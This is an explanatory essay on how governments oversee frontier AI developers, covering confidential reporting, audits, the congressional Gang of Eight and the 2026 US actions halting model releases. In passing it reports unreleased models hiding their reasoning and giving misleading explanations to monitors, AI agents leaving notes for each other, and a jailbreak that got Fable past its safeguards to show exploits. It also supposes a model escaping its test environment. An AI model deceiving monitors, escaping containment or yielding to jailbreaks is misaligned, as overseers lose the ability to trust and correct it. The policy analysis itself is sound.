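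According to IBTimes UK, the sources for Axios' 24 November 2026 report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI described systems that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some staff wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Staff also debated whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

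An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. If so, the company has already held back at least once, though because of the model's security rather than its behaviour.

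The warnings are hard to weigh because the sources were anonymous and the published accounts give no test results. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the companies had already told officials the same things in private. But more than two dozen people were willing to talk, which suggests that a frontier developer would struggle to hide a serious danger for long. In the model's terms, d may already be higher than the weakness of the law suggests. However, these people talked to a reporter, who couldn't inspect the models or order anyone to do anything. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

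If models give misleading explanations, a developer whose testers believe them could also file a false report without lying.

After Reuters reported on an episode that OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour by models. OpenAI hadn't discussed the episode publicly until then, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

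### How to find out whether a report is true

When a dangerous ability appears only in a company's own tests, there is no victim who might notice and complain, as there is with a break-in. Only people with access to the company can discover that a report is false or missing. There are several ways to give more people that access or make them more willing to speak.

An auditor can compare a company's reports with its test logs, internal messages and records of computer use. These records can be very detailed, and OpenAI's reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident was often accurate to the minute. But an auditor couldn't read them all. According to Information Age, OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors and spending more than $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. An outside auditor would need the right to have the company run specific searches, and some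 way to check that it ran them honestly. Even a yearly audit can deter a company that expects to get caught eventually. Companies do little of this checking themselves. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside testers who work inside the company and can use its unreleased models, much like the inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed. An evaluator at OpenAI in late June could have seen the alarm and asked why the test was continuing. Evaluators also learn from casual conversation, which a company's lawyers can't edit the way they edited the answers METR received. But evaluators could come to depend on the company for access and income, so they should be free to contact officials without its permission, and someone else should choose and pay them.

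**Regular reports on fixed measures.** The America First Policy Institute suggests that leading companies report their best undisclosed models to agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury, perhaps monthly. The reports would include test scores, the computing power devoted to these models and known security weaknesses. The institute estimates that such models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and points out that Executive Order 14409 covers testing only for models that developers plan to release. Requiring the same figures in every report would make concealment harder, because a company that wanted to hide an ability would have to enter a false figure instead of just staying quiet.

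**Protected whistleblowers.** Confidentiality makes it hard for employees to notice a false report, because most of them never see what the company told the government. A tester wouldn't know if the report left out their worst result. The people who ran the tests should read the report before it goes out and be able to attach a dissent. They also need protection if they go to officials on their own. California's protection for safety staff might not cover an engineer who saw AI agents leaving notes for each other. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, which brings it close to the case in the table where strong overseers hear nothing.

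Penalties for false reports directly raise F but not d. With d at 0.1, F would have to exceed 1,000, twice its original value, before the invented developer told strong overseers the truth. Fines like California's are far too small for that, so most of F has to come from lost trust and lawsuits. Personal liability for the executive who signs a report might do more, and could also raise d, since executives who risk prosecution have reason to question their staff harder. But if the law penalises only hiding known dangers, companies benefit from not looking for them, so it would also need to penalise developers that skip required tests or don't keep their logs.

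Australia is considering several of these measures. On 10 November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that can test models independently and impose significant penalties. HeadTopics reports that companies are likely to get some protection from penalties if they report promptly, but the reporting deadline is undecided. OpenAI is expected to face no consequences for the Medicare breach, which the outlet says broke no current law.

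Leniency for companies that report promptly is sensible if it covers only what has already happened. A company that reports a break-in could avoid a fine for it. But if reporting also protected the company from an order to stop using the model, overseers would lose the threat that restrains the company.

These checks work better together. Suppose concealment has a 10 per cent chance of coming out anyway, audits would catch 15 per cent of cases and protected employees would reveal 20 per cent. If the three were independent, the chance of discovery would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8), or about 39 per cent, close to the 0.4 at which the invented developer reported and held back. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a company that never writes a test result down hides it from auditors and also makes it harder for an employee to prove.

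## Overseers with no veto and no staff: the Gang of Eight

Since 1980, American law has let presidents tell only eight members of Congress about their most sensitive covert actions. These members, known as the Gang of Eight, usually learn of an operation before it begins. But they can't stop it, and in practice they haven't been able to consult their staff about it. Their history shows what happens when a confidential channel provides early warning but meets few of the other conditions.

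### What the law gives the eight

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The President must approve a finding, a document stating that the operation serves an identifiable foreign policy aim and is important to national security. He normally reports it in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. If he decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, he can report instead to eight people:

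- the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee
- the Speaker and the minority leader of the House
- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate

The president doesn't need the Gang of Eight's agreement. Senator Howard Baker pushed for a provision in the 1980 law to make clear that Congress doesn't approve operations in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

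The restrictions on whom the eight may consult come from practice, not from the statute. In a letter to President George W. Bush, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that the eight could not take notes, seek advice from their lawyers or discuss a briefing with their committee colleagues (Harman, 2006). The law's sponsors had expected the committees to write their own procedures, and the eight to decide when to tell everyone else. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules, and any that existed seemed to have come from the executive branch.

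In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to transfer the power to limit briefings from the President to the committees. President Obama's advisers threatened to recommend a veto, and in 2010 Congress settled for smaller changes. The President must now give written reasons for limiting access and keep a record of which members he told and when. He must also tell every member of the committees that the eight have received a finding, and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days he must either show every member the finding or send the eight a new statement of reasons for withholding it.

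These changes make it harder to forget about a secret programme. But a president can renew the restriction indefinitely, and the general description can be vague if he thinks secrecy requires it. The amendments also gave the eight no right to consult staff.

### Rockefeller's letter to Cheney

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court approval. The White House briefed a few congressional leaders, including Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. His staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard of the programme on 17 July 2003.

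He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. According to The Washington Times (2005), he wrote by hand because the subject was too secret for his staff or his office computer. He told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his own staff or counsel. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities," he wrote (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope.

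The letter also compared the programme to a data-mining project that the Senate was then defunding, according to Emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010), a post on a national security blog. Senators could vote against the data mining because they knew about it. Rockefeller couldn't tell most of them that the government was already doing something that sounded similar.

There is no public evidence that the letter changed the programme, which continued in secret until The New York Times revealed it in December 2005. Rockefeller then released his letter. Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. Rockefeller replied that he had made his concerns known from the first day. Both could be right, because Rockefeller sent the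 letter to Cheney, and Roberts may never have seen it.

The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'* reports that Cheney later called it "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that Rockefeller wrote it to protect himself. The letter did protect him, but his complaint could still be true, and other leaders described their briefings in much the same way. Bob Graham, who led the committee's Democrats when the programme began, remembered a "fairly mechanical" talk about changes in electronic surveillance. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, successive Democratic leaders in the Senate, said that officials had left out important details. By then they all had a political reason to play down what they had known. Rockefeller's letter is better evidence because he wrote it more than two years before the scandal.

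The legal basis for such limited briefings was also doubtful. Harman argued that the Gang of Eight procedure covers only covert actions, which the statute defines to exclude activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. On her reading, the full committees should have heard about the surveillance from the start. The executive branch has nevertheless continued to notify only the eight of some other sensitive intelligence work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

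### The meeting of 10 March 2004

In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that the surveillance programme was lawful. The Attorney General, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. On 10 March, the day before the programme's authorisation ran out, White House officials called the Gang of Eight to the Situation Room. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, later said the purpose was to inform them of Comey's position and explore changing the law. But the White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the eight heard about Comey's objection from people who disagreed with it.

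Gonzales told the Senate in 2007 that the leaders' consensus had been to continue, at least for the time being. Nancy Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle, who were in the room, denied it. *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, from Pelosi's office, says they told Cheney at the meeting that there was no consensus.

The main written evidence is a set of notes by Gonzales. Bush told him to record the meeting, and he wrote down the leaders' reactions within a few days, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008). No similar notes by the leaders have come to light, but they may not have been allowed to take any. Gonzales later took his notes home and didn't keep them in a safe there.

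The two sides may also have meant different things by "the programme". According to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*, which five inspectors general produced in 2009, the department objected to activities other than the interception of calls that Bush had approved in the same orders. If a leader supported the interception but opposed the rest, he or she could deny having agreed to continue and Gonzales could remember agreement without either being dishonest.

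Bush renewed the programme on 11 March without the department's approval. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials prepared to resign. On 17 March Bush modified some of the disputed activities and ended others.

The officials who forced this change could study the programme's legal basis together. The White House controlled who could know about the programme, and for the first year and a half it let only one lawyer from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel work on it. When he left, his successors checked his opinions and found serious errors. For example, he had argued that the law on surveillance didn't apply in wartime, without mentioning that it explicitly allowed 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war. A lawyer on Rockefeller's staff might have spotted that omission. Comey and Mueller could also threaten to resign months before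 a presidential election, which the public would notice.

### What the CIA said about interrogation

From 2002 the CIA used harsh methods on terrorism suspects, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. It briefed only the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence committees about them, a practice based on custom, not on the statute.

In 2009 the CIA released a list of these briefings. The entry for September 2002 indicated that Pelosi and Porter Goss, then the chairman of the House committee, had heard about methods that interrogators had already used. Pelosi said the briefers had told her they weren't using waterboarding. Goss's recollection was closer to the CIA's account. Graham, who kept a detailed daily diary, found that he hadn't been briefed on three of the four dates the CIA listed for him, and the agency accepted the correction. Emptywheel's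 *Rockefeller to Politico Read the Damn SSCI Narrative Already* (2009) points out that the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, wouldn't vouch for the agency's records.

So it is unclear how much Pelosi knew, but the dispute over Graham's dates shows how useful an independent record can be. The record of names and dates that Congress required in 2010 would help with similar disputes about covert actions, but it doesn't have to include what anyone said. In 2005, Rockefeller proposed a committee investigation of the interrogations but failed to get one. The other committee members weren't fully briefed until the day in September 2006 when Bush told the public.

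### Pelosi and the Iraqi elections

A private objection may have helped limit a covert operation in 2004. Bush's advisers had a secret finding that proposed a CIA operation to help candidates whom Washington favoured in Iraq's first elections after the invasion. Time's *How Much U.S. Help?* reports that lawmakers from both parties questioned the plan. Rediff's *CIA's Iraq plan shot down*, which is based on Time's reporting, says that Pelosi, then the House minority leader, "came unglued" when she learned of it and telephoned Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to complain. It also says that the administration had to scale the plan back.

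A White House spokesperson went further in 2005, saying the administration had rescinded the plan because of opposition in Congress. But the spokesperson was responding to an article by the journalist Seymour Hersh, whose unnamed sources said the operation had gone ahead anyway, run by retired CIA officers with money that Congress hadn't necessarily approved. Democracy Now!'s *Sy Hersh Charges Bush Admin Interfered in Iraq Elecs* reports both claims. According to NBC News' *U.S. denies it tried to influence Iraq vote*, officials denied covertly helping individual candidates but wouldn't say whether any parties had received secret support.

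Rice may have mattered as much as Pelosi. A 2007 newspaper column, reposted in Ink 19's *Pelosi and Rice save democracy…in Iraq* (2007), said both women had opposed the plan. Pelosi's call probably helped shrink or stop the official operation, but nobody outside the government can be sure all the activity ended.

Her position was still better than Rockefeller's in several ways. She could understand without technical advice what was wrong with secretly helping candidates in an election that Bush was presenting as free. Other lawmakers had heard of the plan and disliked it too. The election was months away, so officials could drop the idea easily, whereas the surveillance had been running for almost two years when Rockefeller learned of it. If the plan had leaked, it would have badly embarrassed the White House in Iraq.

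### What a member can do without a veto

Defenders of the system point out that an informed member can still act. Pete Hoekstra, a Republican who led his party on the House Intelligence Committee, said it was "nuts" for members to claim that they couldn't do anything. He had complained to Bush at least once and gotten a policy changed, according to a news story that the Congressional Research Service cites. Belonging to Bush's party probably helped. Members have at least six options, all of which work less well in secret.

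| What a member can do | How secrecy weakens it |
|---|---|
| Object during the briefing | The member can't check the facts with an expert before responding |
| Write an objection for the record | Hardly anyone is allowed to read it |
| Press the President | The President knows that the member can't rally colleagues or voters |
| Withhold money | Most of the members whose votes are needed don't know what they would be cutting |
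| Pass a law | A bill banning a programme would have to describe it |
| Disclose the programme | The member may lose access to secrets or face punishment by colleagues |

Money looks like the strongest of these. An intelligence agency can't spend money on an activity that Congress has refused to fund. But the CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve that Congress has already filled. The eight would have to wait until the agency asked for more, by which time the operation might be over, and then persuade the committees to refuse. That would probably mean telling the committees about the operation, which the President wanted to avoid.

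Public disclosure is the most drastic option. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But the House and Senate can discipline their own members, and the executive branch may refuse to trust a member who has disclosed a secret. A member who isn't sure that a programme is illegal, and can't ask a lawyer, has good reason to stay quiet.

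Publicity doesn't automatically restore these powers, because most of them require a majority. Two months after the surveillance became public, Roberts used a procedural manoeuvre to block a vote on an investigation, according to Rockefeller (*Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote*, 2006). The administration finally briefed the whole committee after Bush nominated Michael Hayden, who had run the programme at the NSA, to lead the CIA, because it needed senators' votes to confirm him.

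### How being told becomes consent

When the surveillance became public, Bush defended it by saying congressional leaders had been briefed on it more than a dozen times. Reid called this very misleading in *Reid Statement on Administration Consultation on Secret Surveillance Program* (2005). He thought 96 of the 100 senators, including 13 of the 15 on the Intelligence Committee, probably first learned of the programme from the newspaper. Rockefeller complained that the administration was implying "implicit consent", according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*.

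Bush's count may well have been accurate. The NSA later listed 17 briefings of members and staff before the programme became public. Hayden told investigators that nobody at any briefing had suggested that the agency stop. Rockefeller's letter to Cheney is consistent with this. Rockefeller wrote that he couldn't judge the programme, which made him unlikely to demand its end, and he didn't ask Cheney to stop anything.

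Silence is therefore poor evidence of approval. A member may say nothing because they like a programme, don't understand it, or assume that objecting is useless. Officials can cite the date of a briefing without revealing secrets, but the member usually can't prove an objection without revealing some. Rockefeller could publish his letter only because Bush had already acknowledged the programme.

A member who kept quiet also has less reason to want an investigation afterwards, because it might examine that silence. Telling a few leaders can therefore give a programme some political protection even if they gain no influence over it. The Senate report on the 1980 law partly encouraged this by expressing the hope that consultation would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". The eight shared responsibility for decisions that the President still made.

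### The case for telling only eight

The arrangement began as an attempt to give Congress more information. In April 1980 President Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Iran and didn't tell the intelligence committees beforehand, because he feared a leak. The mission failed. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought a future president might be willing to tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

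This is a good argument for a rescue mission, because a president can reach eight people quickly and a leak could kill the rescuers. The eight can still raise concerns that nobody in the White House has thought of. The group also has a fairly good record of keeping secrets. The surveillance programme stayed secret for four years, and the person who later admitted to tipping off The New York Times was a Justice Department lawyer, not a member of Congress.

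The argument is weaker for a programme that lasts for years. A president who gives no notice before a covert action must fully inform both committees "in a timely fashion" afterwards, which the members of Congress who negotiated the 1991 law took to mean within a few days. But a president who tells the eight in advance can keep the finding from the rest of both committees for as long as he renews his reasons. Whether telling only the eight is better than giving no advance notice depends mainly on how long the operation lasts and whether the president would otherwise have told nobody. Presidents have also claimed a constitutional power to delay notice further, so a president who doesn't tell the eight may not tell the committees within a few days either.

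### A committee with staff and power

Congress gave an earlier group of secret overseers, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, far more power and staff than the Gang of Eight. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the committee, which had nine senators and nine representatives. It oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons and later promoted and regulated nuclear power. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence agencies.

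The Joint Committee had its own staff with access to nuclear secrets, so it could understand what the Commission told it. It could also act on it. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and it later gained the power to authorise the Commission's spending.

Having staff did carry risks. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb on a night train to Washington. They came from a secret history that the committee's staff had prepared.

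The more serious criticism was that the committee used its power to push the Commission to do more. Its chairman in 1949, Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb when most of the Commission opposed it. The committee later championed nuclear submarines and government support for nuclear power stations. Several of its leading members came from states with large nuclear sites, such as New Mexico and Washington. Other members of Congress, who couldn't see the secrets, tended to defer to it.

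By the early 1970s, critics accused both the committee and the Commission of serving the industry they were supposed to supervise. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974, partly to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, and abolished the committee in 1977.

The committee's supporters could reply that Congress wanted a strong nuclear programme and got one. But if overseers want a technology to succeed, giving them staff and power may only make them better at promoting it. The main remedy is to let in people who don't share their enthusiasm, but secrecy about atomic energy kept many of those people out.

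### What carries over to AI

Rockefeller's difficulty would be at least as great with AI. A legislator can understand the claim "this model can break into a power company" without knowing whether the test behind it was realistic. The April 2026 briefings were better in this respect because the companies spoke to committee staff. If Congress instead gave a few leaders sole access to such reports, those leaders would need technical staff with security clearances and permission to consult that staff.

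A company could also use a briefing as a defence, as Bush did. Suppose a developer tells eight leaders in March that an unreleased model sometimes escapes its test environment. They ask a few questions and go back to their other work. In June the model damages a hospital's computers, and the company announces that congressional leaders knew about the risk and raised no objection. To prevent this defence, a reporting law could state that receiving a report isn't approval and require the overseers to keep their own copy of what the company told them.

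Congress's power of the purse mostly wouldn't work on AI developers. Congress can eventually cut off a CIA operation's funding, but a frontier developer gets most of its money from customers and investors. Cancelling its federal contracts would hurt, though probably not enough to make it abandon a valuable model. AI companies and their executives can also spend money on elections, which the CIA can't do, so the leaders receiving the reports might have a personal reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

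In other ways Congress is in a stronger position with a company than with a president. A company can't veto a bill or claim to be acting as commander in chief. It can't classify its own test results, although the government might. An overseer who doubts a company's account could ask the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing centre to check it. The eight had no independent agency to ask when the NSA itself was briefing them.

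The law also requires the President to tell someone in Congress about a covert action, but no federal law requires a company to tell anyone in Congress about a dangerous model. If Congress created such a requirement, it could borrow from the 2010 amendments the written reasons, the record of names and dates, and the deadline for telling a wider group. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 180 days, though, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after its staff began using it.

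## Stopping a release: the United States review of AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market and got OpenAI to restrict the launch of one of its own. No law gave officials the power to approve AI models, and an order that President Trump signed that month said it did not create that power. Like the Gang of Eight, these officials had no formal veto, but the companies did what they asked.

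### Four kinds of stopping power

An overseer with a *veto* can legally stop an activity by withholding consent, as the Food and Drug Administration can with a new medicine. An overseer with a *power to delay* can hold an activity up for a limited time, after which it goes ahead unless somebody blocks it another way. Under American law, for example, companies planning most large mergers must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and the government has to go to court to block the deal permanently.

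A *right to advise* means that the decision-maker must hear the overseer first but can ignore the advice. The Gang of Eight has roughly this right. A *de facto veto* is the ability to stop an activity in practice, through other powers or pressure, without a legal right of approval. It is the hardest kind to recognise, because a company that gives in will often call its decision voluntary.

It usually helps to ask what happens if the overseer never answers, and what happens to a company that ignores a refusal.

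### The order that Trump nearly signed in May

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

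The draft placed few demands on developers. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities passed a classified threshold. It could then give officials and "trusted partners" early access to find and patch vulnerabilities before the public release. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) puts the government's early access at up to 90 days.

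Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had needed a full 90-day review, officials would have had about six models to test at any one time, compared with two if each review took 30 days.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, conceded that a review could slow companies down and let officials favor some companies over others. They supported the order anyway because they thought that without it, officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and a serious threat would force the White House to improvise. They published this on 26 May, 17 days before the White House began improvising.

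By then Trump had signed a revised version of the order, on 2 June. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition once the 90 days became 30. Although he no longer held his White House post, Sacks had something close to a de facto veto over government policy, since he held up the order for twelve days and got its most important number changed.

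### What the thirty days come before

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The testing process includes a threshold above which a model is "covered". After consulting officials such as the head of CISA, the director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered. Under the framework, developers can ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

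The government's access lasts up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that this period comes before release to trusted partners, although press reports often described it as 30 days before public release. The public may get the model at some later time. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else, or guarantee a public release.

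This makes the cut from 90 days to 30 a smaller concession than it seems. If Mondaq is right that the draft's 90 days ran up to public release, the public could wait longer under the final order, because the partners' period has no maximum. The order also doesn't make clear when a developer should hand over a model it wants to sell to everybody on the same day, without partners getting it first. Counting back 30 days from the launch would be sensible, but the order leaves such details to the framework.

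On paper, a developer doesn't have to submit its model or listen to what officials think of it. The Brennan Center asks who makes the final decision if the 30 days run out while officials are still testing, or if they disagree with the developer about a fix. The developer apparently does, though it would have to consider what else the government might do to it.

Tillipman (2026) notes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the NSA director could designate a model without a request from its developer. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no right they could enforce in court.

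The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Critics later accused the administration of contradicting this, but legally it probably didn't, because the sentence concerns only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves all of agencies' powers under other laws. Still, a company that read the sentence as a promise that nobody would block its model was proved wrong ten days later.

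### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. Five senators described these events in an August letter to the administration (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). According to the letter, a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

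Commerce used export controls, which the government normally uses to keep sensitive technology, such as advanced chips, away from foreign rivals. These controls can also cover what a company shares with foreigners inside the United States. The order's terms did not restrict American users, and Anthropic could have kept its American customers if it had been able to verify nationality. The same order might therefore do much less damage to a company that sells only to businesses it has checked.

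The order was based on a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to *The Weekly Inference*, the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, the jailbreak got Fable to flag security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how somebody could exploit a flaw. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently tipped off the department. *The Fable 5 Recall Isn't Really About Fable 5*, from the newsletter Alex Talks AI, says the tip came from Amazon's security team, though this is a personal newsletter and should be read with some caution. It also reports Anthropic's reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would do the same thing without a jailbreak.

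If that reply was right, attackers lost little when Fable became unavailable, because they could use GPT-5.5. The reply is a weaker objection to the ban on Mythos 5, which may have had abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. In either case, defenders lost a useful tool, since security researchers routinely look for flaws in code.

Fable came back with a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tested. *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic had trained the programs that screen requests to reject more of them. Officials had therefore changed the product as well as delayed it. The commentary also says a developer now probably needs sign-off from "various potential veto points", starting with Commerce and the Pentagon.

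### GPT-5.6 starts with about twenty customers

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was still off the market. On 26 June it announced that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that at the government's request it would first release the models to a small group of trusted partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) collects these statements and dates.

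About 20 organisations approved by the White House got the flagship model at first, according to Steptoe. The list wasn't public, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

Altman's remark is good evidence that the government changed the company's plans, because a developer doesn't normally describe its own voluntary caution as bad news. The restriction also applied during the stage that Executive Order 14409 leaves open-ended, when trusted partners have a model and the public doesn't. The framework didn't exist yet, so officials were choosing partners without published rules.

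OpenAI could legally have refused, but it waited for permission without knowing when it would come. Officials therefore had a de facto veto, which they used only to impose a short delay.

### The framework that outsiders can't read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which also tests American models before release. While the framework is secret, a developer could be breaking an American rule by cooperating with UK AISI, or could refuse to cooperate by citing a rule that doesn't exist.

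On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a separate White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, so it gives officials no new legal power over a release.

### How officials got their way without a licence

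Export controls were the strongest tool, because they take effect at once and threaten most of a developer's income. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had proposed transparency measures with Kokotajlo in 2024, later served in the Trump administration. Willison (2026) quotes his explanation that developers earn back the cost of a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 90 days, an 18-day stop takes up a fifth of it. Ball adds that investors in data centres are counting on customers worldwide. A ban on foreign users would therefore be very expensive even for a company that could keep its American ones.

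Government contracts are slower but could matter more in the long run. Tillipman describes three ways that officials could use them to make a voluntary review compulsory:

- Congress could write the requirement into procurement law. It did this for technology that people with disabilities can use, and the federal standard then spread to private buyers.
- The White House could put it into the rules that every agency follows when it buys AI.
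- A single agency could give a higher score to bidders whose models have gone through the review.

The third way needs no new rule, and a preference of this kind can later become a minimum condition. It also reaches companies that never deal with the government, because a contractor that builds its product on another company's model may have to demand the same commitments from that model's developer. Some people wanted the government to do this openly. In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the administration to deny contracts to developers whose models failed a security review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

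Tillipman mostly describes what could happen, and none of the June restrictions was openly based on a contract. But every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic in February, when the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government also ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but by then Anthropic was fighting the government in several lawsuits.

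Companies also want officials to like them. They need government contracts, permits and favourable laws, and developers were meant to help write the framework. OpenAI promised to take part in the review within days of Trump's signature. Tillipman thinks that agreeing to a voluntary system was also the best argument a company could make against a compulsory one.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 out of goodwill or fear. It might have agreed to a polite request anyway, but it accepted the limits two weeks after Commerce had shut down its main rival's best models, which suggests that it took the threat seriously.

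### Whether the private reports mattered

Anthropic's private reports seem to have played little part in the decision to stop Fable. The tip apparently came from another company and concerned a product anyone could use. Officials might have paid less attention to it if Anthropic hadn't told them throughout the spring how good its models were at hacking, but they would still have had the same power over exports.

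OpenAI's report made more of a difference with GPT-5.6. Officials saw the plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, so they could ask for a limited release instead of withdrawing a model that people already relied on. If OpenAI had told them nothing, they could still have acted after the launch, as they had with Fable, but that would have been worse for everybody.

At a meeting in April, House committee staff got similar information about advanced cyber models but had no such powers, and there is no sign that either company changed its plans as a result. There are too few cases to be sure, but the officials' other powers seem to have had the most influence on the companies' decisions, while the reports affected how early and how gently officials used those powers.

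Other developers may be less candid in later reports, because OpenAI told officials about its model and the release was then delayed. In terms of the earlier model, the events of June raised a, the chance that overseers act, which makes a developer more likely to hide something if it doesn't expect to be caught. A developer should expect to be caught if the model is public, because rivals will test it too, but they can't test a model that stays inside the company.

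### The case for speed and secrecy

People who wanted a short review or none had a reasonable argument. A voluntary review delays the launches of developers that take part, so a cautious company loses customers to a reckless one. If the reckless company is Chinese, the United States loses as well. Early government access might also add only a little security, especially when other models can do nearly the same things.

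Officials who had to act in June could also argue that they had no time for a proper procedure. They had a report that people could bypass the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking tools, and the framework wasn't due until August. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and one of the administration's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

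There are also good reasons to keep the tests secret. Tillipman agrees that a developer who knew the prompts, attack methods and scoring rules could train a model to do well on the benchmark without making it safer. An enemy could also learn what American officials worry about. But neither risk explains why the framework itself has to be secret. Knowing how many days officials have to mark a test, or whom to ask for a second opinion, wouldn't help a developer cheat on it.

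### Objections from left and right

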